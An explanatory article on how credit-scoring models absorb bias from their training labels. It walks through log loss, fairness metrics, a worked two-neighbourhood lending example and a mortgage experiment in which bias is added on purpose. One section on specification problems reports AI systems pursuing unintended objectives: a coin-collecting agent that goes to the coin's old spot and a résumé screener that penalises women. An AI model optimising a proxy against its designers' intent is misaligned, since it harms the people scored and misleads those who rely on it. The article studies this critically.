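# Why credit-scoring models learn the bias in their training data

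## How a credit-scoring model is built

A credit-scoring model is a formula that uses information about a person to estimate how likely they are to fall behind on a loan. Lenders use these estimates to decide whom to lend to and on what terms. *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring* (Valdrighi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a points formula that Durand published in 1941. Applicants earned points for each year of age from 20 up to 50, for having a bank account or real estate, for working in a bank or in government service, and for being a woman. American lenders are no longer allowed to award points based on sex, but modellers still work in much the same way. They collect data on past loans, find which facts about the borrowers were associated with falling behind, and score new applicants on those facts.

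Two companies, FICO and VantageScore, sell the best-known American scores. VantageScore is a joint venture of Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three national credit bureaus, which gather records of people's debts and payments from lenders. Many lenders also build their own models.

### From the application form to the price

When someone applies for a car loan, the lender collects information about their finances. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) lists income statements, tax information, an overview of assets and debts, a household budget and the purpose of the loan as the information retail borrowers provide. The lender adds the applicant's records from the credit bureaus. Any piece of this information that the model may use is a *feature*. VantageScore's *Lender FAQs* groups the features behind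 its scores into six categories: payment history, utilisation (the share of a credit limit that the borrower is using), age and mix of credit, new credit, balances, and available credit.

The model combines the features into an estimated probability of default, say 12%. Commercial scores put the same kind of estimate on a scale such as 300 to 850, where a higher number means a safer borrower. The lender then applies a *cut-off*, the lowest score it will approve. Each lender sets its own cut-off, which is not part of the model. FICO gives the example of one car lender that offers lower interest rates above a score of 680 and another that does so above 720, so an applicant with 700 would get a better offer from the first.

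Credit scores affect the price of a loan as well as its approval. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from American lenders, adjust their upfront fees according to the borrower's score. They now use one pricing grid for two rival scores, Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0, and the lender chooses between them. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* that a borrower whose two scores differ may therefore pay a different price depending on which one the lender uses. According to VantageScore, its model accounted for more than 20% of the mortgages that went into securities in October 2026, up from 5% in September.

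### What counts as default

To fit a model, a modeller needs past cases with known outcomes. The modeller usually picks a past date, takes each borrower's file as it stood on that date, and checks what happened over a fixed period afterwards. The recorded outcome is the *label*. For most credit scores, it is a yes-or-no record of whether the borrower fell at least a set number of days behind on payments within a set number of months.

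VantageScore 5.0 is a current example, intended mainly for credit cards, personal loans and car loans. VantageScore announced its release on 8 July 2026 in *Superior Credit Score Model Stability Reduces Consumer Credit Score Volatility* (2026). According to the company's *Unlocking the Future of Credit Scoring* (2025), the modellers used 15 million credit files, five million from each bureau, covering June 2021 to June 2023. They built the model on 70% of the files and held back 30% to test it. Of the cases used to build the model, 5.6% were 90 or more days past due.

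Ninety days past due is a common threshold for default, but definitions vary. Brunholm and colleagues use data from the Danish lender Nykredit and follow European banking guidelines. They count a borrower as defaulting if, within 12 months, the borrower is more than 90 days past due on a material debt or meets another condition, such as bankruptcy, a write-off, or a restructuring that costs the lender at least 1% of the loan's present value. They predict default among people who already have loans, which is related to scoring new applicants but uses different features. VantageScore's benchmarking tool, RiskRatio, lets users choose delinquency at 30, 60, 90 or 120 days over 6, 12 or 24 months, which makes twelve possible definitions before adding bankruptcies and charge-offs.

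These choices determine how some awkward cases are labeled. Under a 90-day, 24-month definition, a borrower who falls 95 days behind during an illness and then repays everything with interest is labeled as having defaulted, but one who pays on time for 25 months and then stops for good is not.

### Repayment records and decision records

A lender without a long history of finished loans may still have thousands of old applications, each marked "approved" or "denied" by a loan officer. It can train a model using those decisions as labels. The model may have similar features and a similar score to one that predicts default, but it estimates how the loan officers would have decided.

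Bias enters the two kinds of model differently. In a decision record, the label is the loan officer's judgment, so any prejudice in that judgment is part of what the model has to predict. In a repayment record, the label depends on whether payments arrived. Past decisions still affect it, but less directly. They determined who got a loan and therefore who appears in the data, since nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid (the *selective labels* problem). They also set the terms, and a borrower who had to accept a higher interest rate has larger instalments to miss. *A Literature Review on Bias in Supervised Machine Learning* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues, 2024), a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, similarly distinguishes data that represent some groups poorly from data that carry forward past beliefs.

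### Two ways of fitting the formula

According to Brunholm and colleagues, logistic regression is the industry standard, partly because lenders can easily justify it to regulators. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features to get a number z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For example, with invented weights, z might equal −3 + 2 × utilisation + 0.8 × late payments. An applicant who uses half of the available credit and has no late payments then gets z = −2, a default probability of 12%. One late payment raises z to −1.2 and the probability to 23%. Boosted decision trees are more flexible. A decision tree sorts borrowers by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether utilisation is above 60%, and gives each resulting group its own estimate. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the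 earlier ones. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) points out that in a traditional scorecard, utilisation of 85% has the same value in a fifteen-year file without a late payment as in a two-year file with recent ones. Boosted trees can weight that utilisation differently in the two files.

Either way, the computer needs a measure of how badly a candidate formula fits, usually *log loss*. If the formula gave a borrower a default probability p, the penalty is −ln(p) when the label is "default" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "repaid". For the applicant at 23%, the penalty is 1.46 if the record shows a default and 0.26 if it does not. Training adjusts the weights or the trees to make the average penalty small. The calculation uses only the features and the labels, and with enough data the best attainable formula gives the true frequency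 of the recorded label, whatever process produced that label.

### What the score is supposed to estimate

The *intended function* is the rule the designer wants. One natural choice is the true chance that an applicant would repay a loan on fair terms. No file records that chance, so designers have the model predict a measurable substitute, called a *proxy target*. For example, "ninety days past due within two years" is a proxy for failing to repay, and "denied by a loan officer" is a proxy for being a bad risk.

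Some differences between the recorded label and the outcome of interest are harmless, or at least affect everyone equally. *Label bias* is a systematic difference that affects one group more than another. Loan officers produce it when they turn down creditworthy immigrants more often than equally creditworthy natives. A lender would also produce it in repayment records by quietly rescheduling some customers' missed payments while reporting those of others.

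The groups of most concern here share a *protected attribute*, a characteristic on which the law forbids lenders to discriminate, such as race, sex or national origin. Lenders commonly keep these attributes out of their models. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) presents an example scorecard that predicts 90-day delinquency within two years and leaves out two of the available features for fairness. Excluding a protected attribute has limited effect when other features are *proxy variables*, meaning that they carry information about it. For example, a postcode is a proxy for race where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) show in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that many features only slightly correlated with group membership can also predict it with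 high accuracy when combined.

People disagree about the intended function of a credit score, which is also difficult to measure. A lender cares about profit, which depends on interest, fees and the size of losses as well as on whether someone defaults. Public officials may want a score to widen access to credit. When the US government admitted new mortgage scores in April 2026, William Pulte, director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), praised them for "helping millions of Americans who responsibly pay rent qualify for mortgages", in FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026). An applicant may want something else, such as a decision that takes account of why a payment was late, or one that the applicant can do something about. A model may serve one of these purposes well and another badly, so a complaint that a score is "wrong" is hard to assess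 without knowing what the score was meant to estimate.

### Measuring accuracy and fairness

Let Y = 1 if a borrower defaults and Y = 0 if the borrower repays. Let R be the model's estimated probability of default, D = 1 if the lender approves the application, and A the applicant's group.

The most common measure of accuracy is *AUC* (short for "area under the curve"), the chance that the model ranks a random bad case as riskier than a random good one:

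AUC = P(R_i > R_j | Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) reports a test in which a popular form of boosted trees reached 0.94 and logistic regression reached 0.77. But Brunholm and colleagues got a linear model to match boosted trees by giving it daily account histories instead of monthly summaries. AUC depends only on how the model ranks people, so a model can have a high AUC even if every probability it predicts is too high.

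Researchers have proposed dozens of measures of fairness. Three matter most for credit.

*Equal approval rates*, also called demographic parity, requires that the lender approve the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

*Equal opportunity* requires equal approval rates among those who would repay:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced this definition, with loan repayment as an example. (They write repayment as Y = 1. Credit modellers usually do the reverse, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

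*Calibration* by group requires that an estimate mean the same thing for everyone. Of the people in each group with an estimated risk of 10%, 10% should default:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a

Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each. The model gives every applicant a default risk of either 5% or 30%, and these risks are exactly right in both groups. The lender approves only applicants with a 5% risk.

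| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants at 5% risk, all approved | 80 | 40 |
| Applicants at 30% risk, all denied | 20 | 60 |
| Applicants who would repay | 90 | 80 |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 76 | 38 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 84% | 48% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, yet a creditworthy member of group B has about a one in two chance of getting the loan, compared with five in six for a creditworthy member of group A. Every label in this example is correct. The gap arises because the features identify good borrowers less accurately in group B, where more of them share a score with riskier people.

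All of the measures are open to dispute. Hardt and colleagues object to equal approval rates because a lender could meet the requirement by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. They also object that where repayment rates differ, the requirement rules out even a model that predicts every outcome correctly. Equal opportunity allows such a model, but real models are imperfect. When default rates differ between groups, the most accurate model will generally have different error rates for each group, so equalizing those rates can make predictions worse for someone. Barocas and colleagues describe that objection and answer that unequal error rates at least show who is harmed by the model's mistakes.

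Calibration has the opposite weakness of being rather easy to achieve. Barocas and colleagues explain that ordinary training tends to produce it, provided the features reveal group membership well enough. This affects how much weight to give the industry's own tests. VantageScore checks whether consumers with similar scores have similar default rates, and its *Lender FAQs* conclude that the scores have no statistical bias with respect to any protected group. This check is a calibration test, or close to one, and the model in the table would pass it.

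Computing approval rates requires only a list of applicants and decisions. Equal opportunity and calibration also require Y, which in practice is whichever label the lender has on file. If that label is "approved by a loan officer", a test of equal opportunity only checks whether the model accepts the same share of officer-approved applicants from each group, and denying creditworthy applicants whom the officers wrongly turned away counts as correct. A model that reproduced the officers' decisions exactly would also have a perfect AUC of 1 when measured against them.

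## A worked example: two neighbourhoods and a biased lending record

When a lender trains a model on its loan officers' past decisions, the score that minimises log loss is the rate at which the officers approved applicants with the same features. The proof takes a few lines of calculus. In the invented example after it, a moderate bias in the officers' decisions leads to a much larger gap in approvals or no gap at all, depending on the features and the cut-off.

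### What log loss rewards

Take all the applicants who share one set of features, such as everyone who lives in a certain neighbourhood. Officers approved a fraction q of them and denied the rest. The model has to give them all the same score p, which here is an estimated probability of approval, so a higher score is better for the applicant. Averaging the log-loss penalty over the approved and the denied gives

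L(p) = −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this function is

L′(p) = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p))

For scores between 0 and 1, the denominator is positive, so the slope has the same sign as p − q. As the score rises, the penalty falls while p is below q and increases once p is above q, so the minimum is at p = q. For example, if the officers approved 80% of these applicants, the average penalty is 0.500 for a score of 80%, 0.526 for 70% and 0.545 for 90%.

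Statisticians call a penalty with this property *strictly proper*. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives much the same proof, and *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) credits the logarithmic rule to a 1952 paper by Good. A large part of log loss's appeal is that predicting the true probability gives the lowest average penalty. But this is the true probability of the label, and the designer may want to predict a different quantity, such as the share r of these applicants who would repay. Since r does not appear in L(p), if q is 64%, the score with the lowest average penalty is 64% whether r is 80% or 30%.

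Collecting more data does not bring r into the formula either. The approval rate in a small sample may differ from q by chance, and a larger sample brings the estimate closer to q. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, distinguish a true label function, which nobody observes, from a biased one that generates the data. They point out that it is difficult to fit a model to the true function without some further assumption about how the two are related.

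### The lending record

Suppose a lender has 1,000 past applications, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. In each group, 80% would repay. Most Bs live in a neighbourhood called South and most As in one called North, but where people live has no bearing on whether they would repay. The loan officers denied everyone who would have defaulted. They also denied a quarter of the Bs who would have repaid.

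| | Applicants | Would repay | Approved by officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| South, group A | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| South, group B | 400 | 320 | 240 |
| **South, total** | 500 | 400 | 320 (64%) |
| North, group A | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| North, group B | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| **North, total** | 500 | 400 | 380 (76%) |

Overall, the officers denied 20% of As and 40% of Bs. The lender now trains a model on these decisions with neighbourhood as its only feature, leaving out group membership. By the result above, the best score is 64% for South and 76% for North, but both should be 80%. The bias has lowered the score by 16 points in South, where four in five applicants are Bs, and by 4 points in North.

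With a cut-off of 70%, the lender approves everyone in North and nobody in South. It therefore denies 80% of B, twice the rate under the officers, and 20% of A, the same rate as before. But the As it denies now include 80 creditworthy people in South whom the officers had approved. The lender is also worse off. The officers approved 700 people who would all repay, whereas the model approves 500, of whom 100 would default.

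Neighbourhood doesn't help predict repayment, so no model based on it alone could match the officers at spotting defaulters. A model that gave the intended answer, 80% for both neighbourhoods, would approve all 1,000 applicants, but it would at least treat the two neighbourhoods alike.

### Why tests on the same record miss the error

Training favours the wrong model by a clear margin. The officers approved 70% of all applicants, so a score of 80% for everyone has an average log loss of

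−0.7 ln(0.8) − 0.3 ln(0.2) = 0.639

The trained model's loss is 0.653 in South and 0.551 in North, or 0.602 on average. If the lender could measure both models against actual repayment, the order would reverse, with a loss of 0.500 for the intended answer and 0.533 for the trained model.

Testing on held-back applications does not reveal the bias, because the same officers decided those applications, and the trained model predicts their decisions better than the intended answer does. The model also looks well calibrated, since the officers approved 64% of the people with a score of 64%. Its AUC for predicting approval, counting ties as half, is 0.57, compared with 0.50 for the intended answer. Its AUC for predicting repayment would be only 0.50. *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (2017) similarly warns that when a sample is unrepresentative, a test on data from the same sample will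 not reveal the problem.

If the lender knows who belongs to which group, it will notice that the model denies far more Bs than As. But if it then checks calibration by group, the model will seem to score Bs too high, because the officers approved 60% of Bs in both neighbourhoods and the model scores them at 64% or 76%. Adjusting the model to match the officers' record would lower Bs' scores further.

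Two different histories would produce the same record. In one, 80% of Bs would repay and the officers wrongly denied a quarter of those. In the other, only 60% of Bs would repay and the officers made no mistakes. The counts for neighbourhood, group and decision are the same in both cases, so no statistical test on those three columns can distinguish them. The lender needs information from elsewhere, such as whether similar applicants repaid loans from another lender.

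The example also shows that giving a model every available feature, as is commonly advised, can make its predictions of repayment worse. Without neighbourhood, the model would score everyone at 70%. Its loss would be worse on the record (0.611 instead of 0.602) but better on actual repayment (0.526 instead of 0.533). Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove a general version for squared error in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. They show that leaving a feature out of a model fitted to a proxy label does no harm, and usually helps, if the full model's predictions are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the true outcome among people who match on all the other features.

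Their main example is criminal risk assessment, where arrest is the proxy for offending and the same behaviour leads to more arrests in heavily policed neighbourhoods. They had real arrest data but simulated the offending, because nobody records it. A lender would have the same trouble applying their rule, which requires some knowledge of the true outcome.

### Adding a feature that identifies good borrowers

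Now suppose the application form includes a feature that shows exactly who would repay. The lender retrains the model on the same decisions, using this feature as well as neighbourhood. Applicants who would default score 0%, since the officers denied them all. Of the 400 creditworthy applicants in South, the officers approved 320, so these applicants score 80%. In North, the officers approved 380 of the 400 creditworthy applicants, so they score 95%.

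All the creditworthy applicants are now above the 70% cut-off. The lender approves 80% of each group and makes no bad loans. This is better than the officers managed, even though the model is trained on the same biased labels as before.

The scores are still biased, however. Creditworthy As have an average score of 92% and creditworthy Bs 83%, when both should have 100%. If the lender used the scores to set interest rates, creditworthy people in South would pay more. If it raised the cut-off to 85%, it would deny everyone in South again and approve 64% of A but only 16% of B. Training would also still penalise the correct scores. Giving every creditworthy applicant 100% would make the log loss infinite, because the officers denied 100 of them. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that one such case is enough.

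A short formula covers both versions of the example. Among applicants with the same features, let s be the share who would repay, and let d be the share of those creditworthy applicants whom the officers denied. Since the officers also denied everyone who would default, the score is

score = s × (1 − d)

In South, d is 20%. With neighbourhood as the only feature, s is 80% and the score is 64%. With the better feature, s is 100% for the creditworthy applicants and their score is 80%. The bias changes the lender's decision only when s reaches the cut-off but s × (1 − d) falls below it. Better features move s away from the cut-off, so the labels can contain some bias without changing the decision, but they don't reduce d.

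### When the cut-off amplifies the bias

The table compares the officers with four possible models, all using the officers' decisions as labels and a cut-off of 70%.

| | Average score, A | Average score, B | Approved, A | Approved, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | – | – | 80% | 60% |
| Model using neighbourhood only | 73.6% | 66.4% | 80% | 20% |
| Model using neighbourhood and the repayment feature | 73.6% | 66.4% | 80% | 80% |
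| Model using group membership only | 80% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Model using everything the officers relied on | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% |

The last model copies the bias exactly. Suppose the officers turned down precisely the creditworthy Bs who had recently moved to the country, and the form gives the date of arrival. A flexible model could then predict every decision with certainty and would repeat each one.

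The two neighbourhood models have identical average scores. The gap between the groups is only 7 points, compared with the officers' 20, because neighbourhood is an imperfect guide to group membership. With neighbourhood as the only feature, however, the cut-off turns that 7-point gap into a 60-point gap in approvals. A lender that looked only at average scores might conclude that the model had reduced the bias.

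Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that when a model predicts a human decision and group membership is one of its inputs, more bias in the decision-makers can only make its predictions less favourable to the group they disfavour. They work with squared error and police searches, but the same reasoning applies to loans. When group membership is not an input, the effect depends on how well other features predict it.

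The cut-off can also make the effect of bias abrupt. If the officers had wrongly denied 15% of creditworthy Bs instead of 25%, South's score would have been 70.4%, and the lender would have approved everyone there. At 16%, the score would have been 69.8%, and the lender would have approved nobody. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, find a similar tipping point in a model that has group membership as an input. They assume that even the best rule makes some errors, and that a biased process marks a fixed fraction of group B's good cases as bad. Once more than half of the Bs whom the best rule would accept are recorded as bad, the rule with the fewest errors on the record rejects every B. If the best rule is wrong 20% of the time, this happens when the process mislabels more than 37.5% of B's good cases. Their result assumes unlimited data, so a shortage of data cannot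 be the cause.

This kind of amplification can happen even when the labels are correct. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) examines a commercial voter file whose vendor estimates each person's race and then records the most likely category. In North Carolina, this undercounted African-American voters by 28.2%. Poorly calibrated probabilities accounted for 16.3 points, and converting probabilities to categories accounted for the other 11.9. The paper also proves that picking the most likely category causes bias even with perfectly calibrated probabilities, unless the predictions are free of error. Estimating race is a different task from approving loans, but in both, a rule that turns uncertain estimates into yes-or-no answers gives everyone with the same score the same answer.

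Bias amplification seems to depend a good deal on how easily a model can recognise the group compared with the outcome. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to sort images into two classes. They created two artificial groups by inverting the colours of some images, and inverted more in one class than in the other. The networks amplified this imbalance mainly when inversion was easier to recognise than the class itself. The neighbourhood-only model is an extreme case, since its one feature carries information about group but none about repayment. These experiments used images, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a loan portfolio. Other researchers have looked for it in real mortgage decisions to which they deliberately added bias.

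### The specification problem

AI safety researchers call this kind of mismatch a *specification problem*, in which the objective the designer wrote down differs from the one the designer had in mind. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer builds into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). In the lending example, the ideal specification is to estimate the chance of repayment, the design specification is to minimise log loss on the officers' decisions, and the revealed specification is to turn away everyone in South.

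Rudner and Toner suggest that a résumé-screening tool at Amazon had the same problem. Its developers trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired, and it gave lower ratings to résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool. Rudner and Toner worry more about subtle cases like this than about obvious ones, because developers may not find the subtle ones in tests before release.

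Many engineers would call this a data problem, since log loss would have produced correct scores if the labels had been correct. But choosing the officers' decisions as labels was also part of stating the objective, because a loss function does not define an objective until someone supplies the labels. Whichever description is used, the more important point is that improving the fit to those labels will not help.

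Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make this separation formally. They divide a model's shortfall on its stated objective into three parts:

- *approximation error*, because the chosen type of formula cannot express the best answer;
- *estimation error*, because the training sample differs from the population;
- *optimisation error*, because the computer stops before finding the best fit.

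If the 1,000 applications are the whole population, all three errors are zero in the lending example. The model predicts the officers' decisions from neighbourhood as well as possible, but its score for South is still 16 points too low. This remaining error comes from the difference between the stated objective and the intended one, and Maier and colleagues point out that limiting the first three errors does not limit it.

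Too little data is a different problem. With only 50 past applications from South, the approval rate in the sample would typically be about 7 points away from 64%. More than one time in five, it would be 70% or higher, and the lender would approve everyone in South by chance. With 5,000 applications, this would almost never happen, so more data makes the unfair result more certain. More data does help in other cases. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) found that logistic regression can give too much weight to many weak features when the training set is small, so that it predicts one outcome too often. In the paper's simulations, this effect shrank with more data.

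Poor generalisation is a different problem again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that this can happen even when the goal is perfectly specified, because going to the usual place and collecting the coin earn the same reward during training. A credit model could be trained on correct repayment labels from a town where everyone who banked at a certain branch worked for one reliable employer. It would fail in a similar way if the lender used it after that employer had closed, and new repayment data would expose the error. The model in the lending example is wrong even if circumstances stay the same, and new decisions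 by the same officers would only confirm its scores.

On this record, the intended answer is measurably worse than the biased one, so a lender that picks its model by log loss will reject it. The situation is different when several models predict equally well, an issue that arose at the lender Upstart, because a lender can then choose the fairest without losing accuracy.

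## A model trained on mortgage decisions with bias added on purpose

In the example of the two neighbourhoods, the officers' errors were easy to count because we knew how many people would repay. A real lending record shows that a lender denied someone, but not whether a fair lender would have approved them. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) had this problem when they studied nearly all US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019 in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*. They found large gaps in denial rates between racial and ethnic groups, and smaller but still meaningful gaps among applicants with similar finances. They do not call the remaining gaps discrimination, because lenders also see facts about applicants that are missing from the data.

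Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, adds a known amount of bias to real mortgage decisions. A model is trained on the altered decisions, and its predictions are compared with the original ones. This comparison measures how much of the added bias the model learns and how much of it various remedies remove. The experiment does not address any bias the original decisions may already contain.

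### Doubling a denial rate

The data cover 2,067,993 applications from 2018 for 30-year home-purchase loans without government insurance. Mortgage lenders in the United States have to ask applicants about their ethnicity and report the answers, which makes the experiment possible. Lenders denied 9.5% of applicants who reported Hispanic or Latino ethnicity ("Hispanic applicants") and 6.2% of everyone else. Hispanic applicants made up 7.2% of the sample.

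Tenev randomly switched approvals of Hispanic applicants to denials until the group's denial rate had doubled to 19.1%. By the paper's figures, this changed about 14,000 decisions, a little over a tenth of the group's approvals. Tenev left other applicants' decisions unchanged, then trained XGBoost, a popular program for boosted decision trees, on 80% of the altered data and tested it on the rest. The features were credit score, income, debt-to-income ratio, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, several facts about the property, and its state and county. They did not include ethnicity. Tenev set the cut-off so that the model would deny 7.2% of applicants, the same share as in the altered data.

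The model denied 17.3% of Hispanic applicants, about four fifths of the way from the original rate to the altered one.

Because the added denials were random, nothing on the form identifies the applicants who received them. But the form includes details that correlate with being Hispanic, such as the county, and the model can lower the score of every applicant with those details, just as the neighbourhood model lowered the score of everyone in South.

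Tenev says this need not happen everywhere. Some models are too simple to tell two groups apart, and some groups differ too little in the available features for any model to do so. The experiment tested only boosted trees, and it shows that the clues in American mortgage data are strong enough for them to use.

### Why the ranking within the group survived

The added bias barely changed how the model ranked Hispanic applicants against one another. Its AUC within the group, measured against the original decisions, was 0.765, the same as for a model that had ethnicity as a feature.

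Random denials explain this. Switching a tenth of the approvals multiplies each group member's chance of approval by the same factor, about 0.89. Someone with a 95% chance drops to 85% and someone with an 80% chance drops to 72%, so the safer applicant stays ahead. Both, however, have fallen behind non-Hispanic applicants with identical finances, and the lender applies one cut-off to everybody. (Without ethnicity as a feature, the drop varies with how strongly an applicant's other features suggest the group, so the order could change a little. Here it barely did.)

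A lender could test the model only against the altered record, where the AUC for Hispanic applicants is 0.626. About half of the group's denials are original, and the model ranks those correctly 76.5% of the time. The other half are random, so it ranks them correctly about 50% of the time. The average is about 0.63, close to the measured AUC. The lender might well conclude that it needs better data on Hispanic applicants' finances, when the fault is in the labels.

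The overall AUC on the altered record would also be misleading. The model with ethnicity as a feature and no correction has the highest AUC on that record, 0.798, compared with 0.776 for the model without ethnicity. On the original decisions, the model without ethnicity does slightly better, with an AUC of 0.784 compared with 0.780.

### Where the weight of a missing attribute goes

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, had already studied what happens when a model leaves out a forbidden characteristic but keeps features that correlate with it. The correlated features take over part of its weight, an effect that economists call *omitted-variable bias*. It is easiest to see in a linear formula. Suppose the recorded decisions follow

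y = a + b·x + c·g

where x is a permitted feature and g is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. If the modeller drops g, the best-fitting weight on x changes from b to

b + c·δ

where δ is the amount by which the average of g rises when x rises by one.

In the two-neighbourhood example, let x be 1 for South and g be 1 for group B. Neighbourhood had no effect of its own on the officers' decisions, so b is 0. The officers approved Bs 20 points less often, so c is −20. Bs were 80% of South and 20% of North, so δ is 0.6. The weight on South is therefore −12 points, the difference between the two scores of 64% and 76%.

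*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes a test based on this reasoning. An auditor trains one model with the protected attribute and one without, then compares how much each relies on a suspect feature. If the reliance falls when the attribute is available, the feature was a proxy for the attribute. In the example, the weight on South goes from −12 to 0.

The shift is large only if the remaining features reveal a lot about an applicant's group, which they often do. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that a model could reconstruct Taiwanese borrowers' gender "with high fidelity" from features such as credit limits.

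Pope and Sydnor propose fitting the formula with g included, so that x keeps its own weight, and then replacing each applicant's g with the population average. Half of the applicants in the example are Bs, so everyone scores 80 − 20 × 0.5 = 70%, and the difference between the neighbourhoods disappears. The scores are still 10 points below the true repayment rate of 80%, because averaging spreads the officers' harshness evenly over all applicants without removing it. Pope and Sydnor tried the method on data from an American system for profiling unemployed workers, and they recommend it over banning the correlated features, which would lose whatever those features legitimately predict.

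### Using ethnicity in training but not in the score

Tenev adapts this method to boosted trees, where ethnicity has no single weight because its effect can depend on every other feature. The trained model scores each applicant 500 times, each time with an ethnicity drawn at random from the population, and the final score is the average. With two groups, this amounts to

score = 0.072 × (prediction if Hispanic) + 0.928 × (prediction if not)

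If the model predicts an 80% chance of approval for an applicant listed as Hispanic and 90% for the same applicant listed as non-Hispanic, the applicant's score would be 89.3%, whichever group they belong to.

A second remedy, introduced in Tenev's paper, takes the most favourable of the predictions, here 90%. The third, an existing method called FairXGBoost, changes the training objective by adding to the usual log loss a penalty for predictions associated with ethnicity. The modeller chooses the penalty's weight.

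| | Denied, Hispanic | Denied, others | AUC against original decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% | – |
| Altered decisions used for training | 19.3% | 6.2% | – |
| Ethnicity left out | 17.3% | 6.4% | 0.784 |
| Fairness penalty | 10.9% | 6.9% | 0.704 |
| Average over groups | 13.5% | 6.7% | 0.785 |
| Most favourable group | 13.6% | 6.7% | 0.785 |

The fairness penalty did best on denial rates but was much the worst at telling good applications from bad ones. Of all the methods, it caught the fewest applicants whom lenders had originally denied and turned away the most non-Hispanic applicants whom they had approved. A less accurate model tends to deny every group at closer to the average rate, so part of the improvement comes from the penalty's lower accuracy. Tenev set the weight of the penalty at 0.2 and calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. A lender would have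 no better way to choose, since it would not have the original decisions to tune against. The comparison may also put the penalty at a slight disadvantage, because Tenev chose the other training settings to suit an uncorrected model and used them for all the methods.

Averaging the predictions and taking the most favourable one give almost the same results because both methods score nearly everybody as if they were not Hispanic. The average is mostly the non-Hispanic prediction, because 93% of applicants are not Hispanic. The non-Hispanic prediction was also the most favourable one for 97% of Hispanic applicants.

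That would matter more if the record were less biased. In the original data, lenders denied 75% of Hispanic applicants with debt-to-income ratios above 80%, compared with 80% of other applicants in that range. Tenev suggests that a minority group's riskier-looking applicants may have strengths that lenders see and the data omit, such as steadier jobs. When Tenev trained the model on the original decisions, 18% of Hispanic applicants got a better prediction when scored as Hispanic. The most-favourable method would use that prediction, whereas averaging would mostly ignore it. *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2024) proposes a general version of averaging that scores everyone under the same fixed mixture of group identities, with any choice of weights.

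Neither method brought the Hispanic denial rate back to 9.5%. This is partly because the cut-off makes every model deny 7.2% of applicants, although lenders originally denied 6.5%. Reducing denials in one group therefore increases them in the other, and the rate for non-Hispanic applicants rose from 6.2% to 6.7%. A lender using these methods would have to decide separately how many applicants to deny, and a number based on the biased record would again be wrong.

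Tenev reports no confidence intervals and warns against reading too much into the ranking of the methods. The main result still looks reliable. The test data include roughly 30,000 Hispanic applicants, so the sampling error in a denial rate is about 0.2 points, far smaller than the difference between 17.3% and 13.5%. The differences between 13.5% and 13.6%, or between AUCs of 0.784 and 0.785, may be due to chance.

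All the corrected models give the same score to two applicants who differ only in ethnicity. Training them still requires data on ethnicity, and Tenev, who works for a federal bank regulator, takes no position on whether using that data is legal.

### Denials aimed at neighbourhoods

Lenders have also discriminated by avoiding neighbourhoods because of who lived there. In a second experiment, Tenev started from the original decisions again and switched applications to denials in the census tracts (small statistical areas within a county) with the highest proportions of Hispanic residents. Tenev added as many denials as before, but this time some went to non-Hispanic applicants.

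Leaving out ethnicity again did not stop the model from learning the bias. The model denied many of the applicants who had received the added denials, even though its inputs included only their county and not their census tract.

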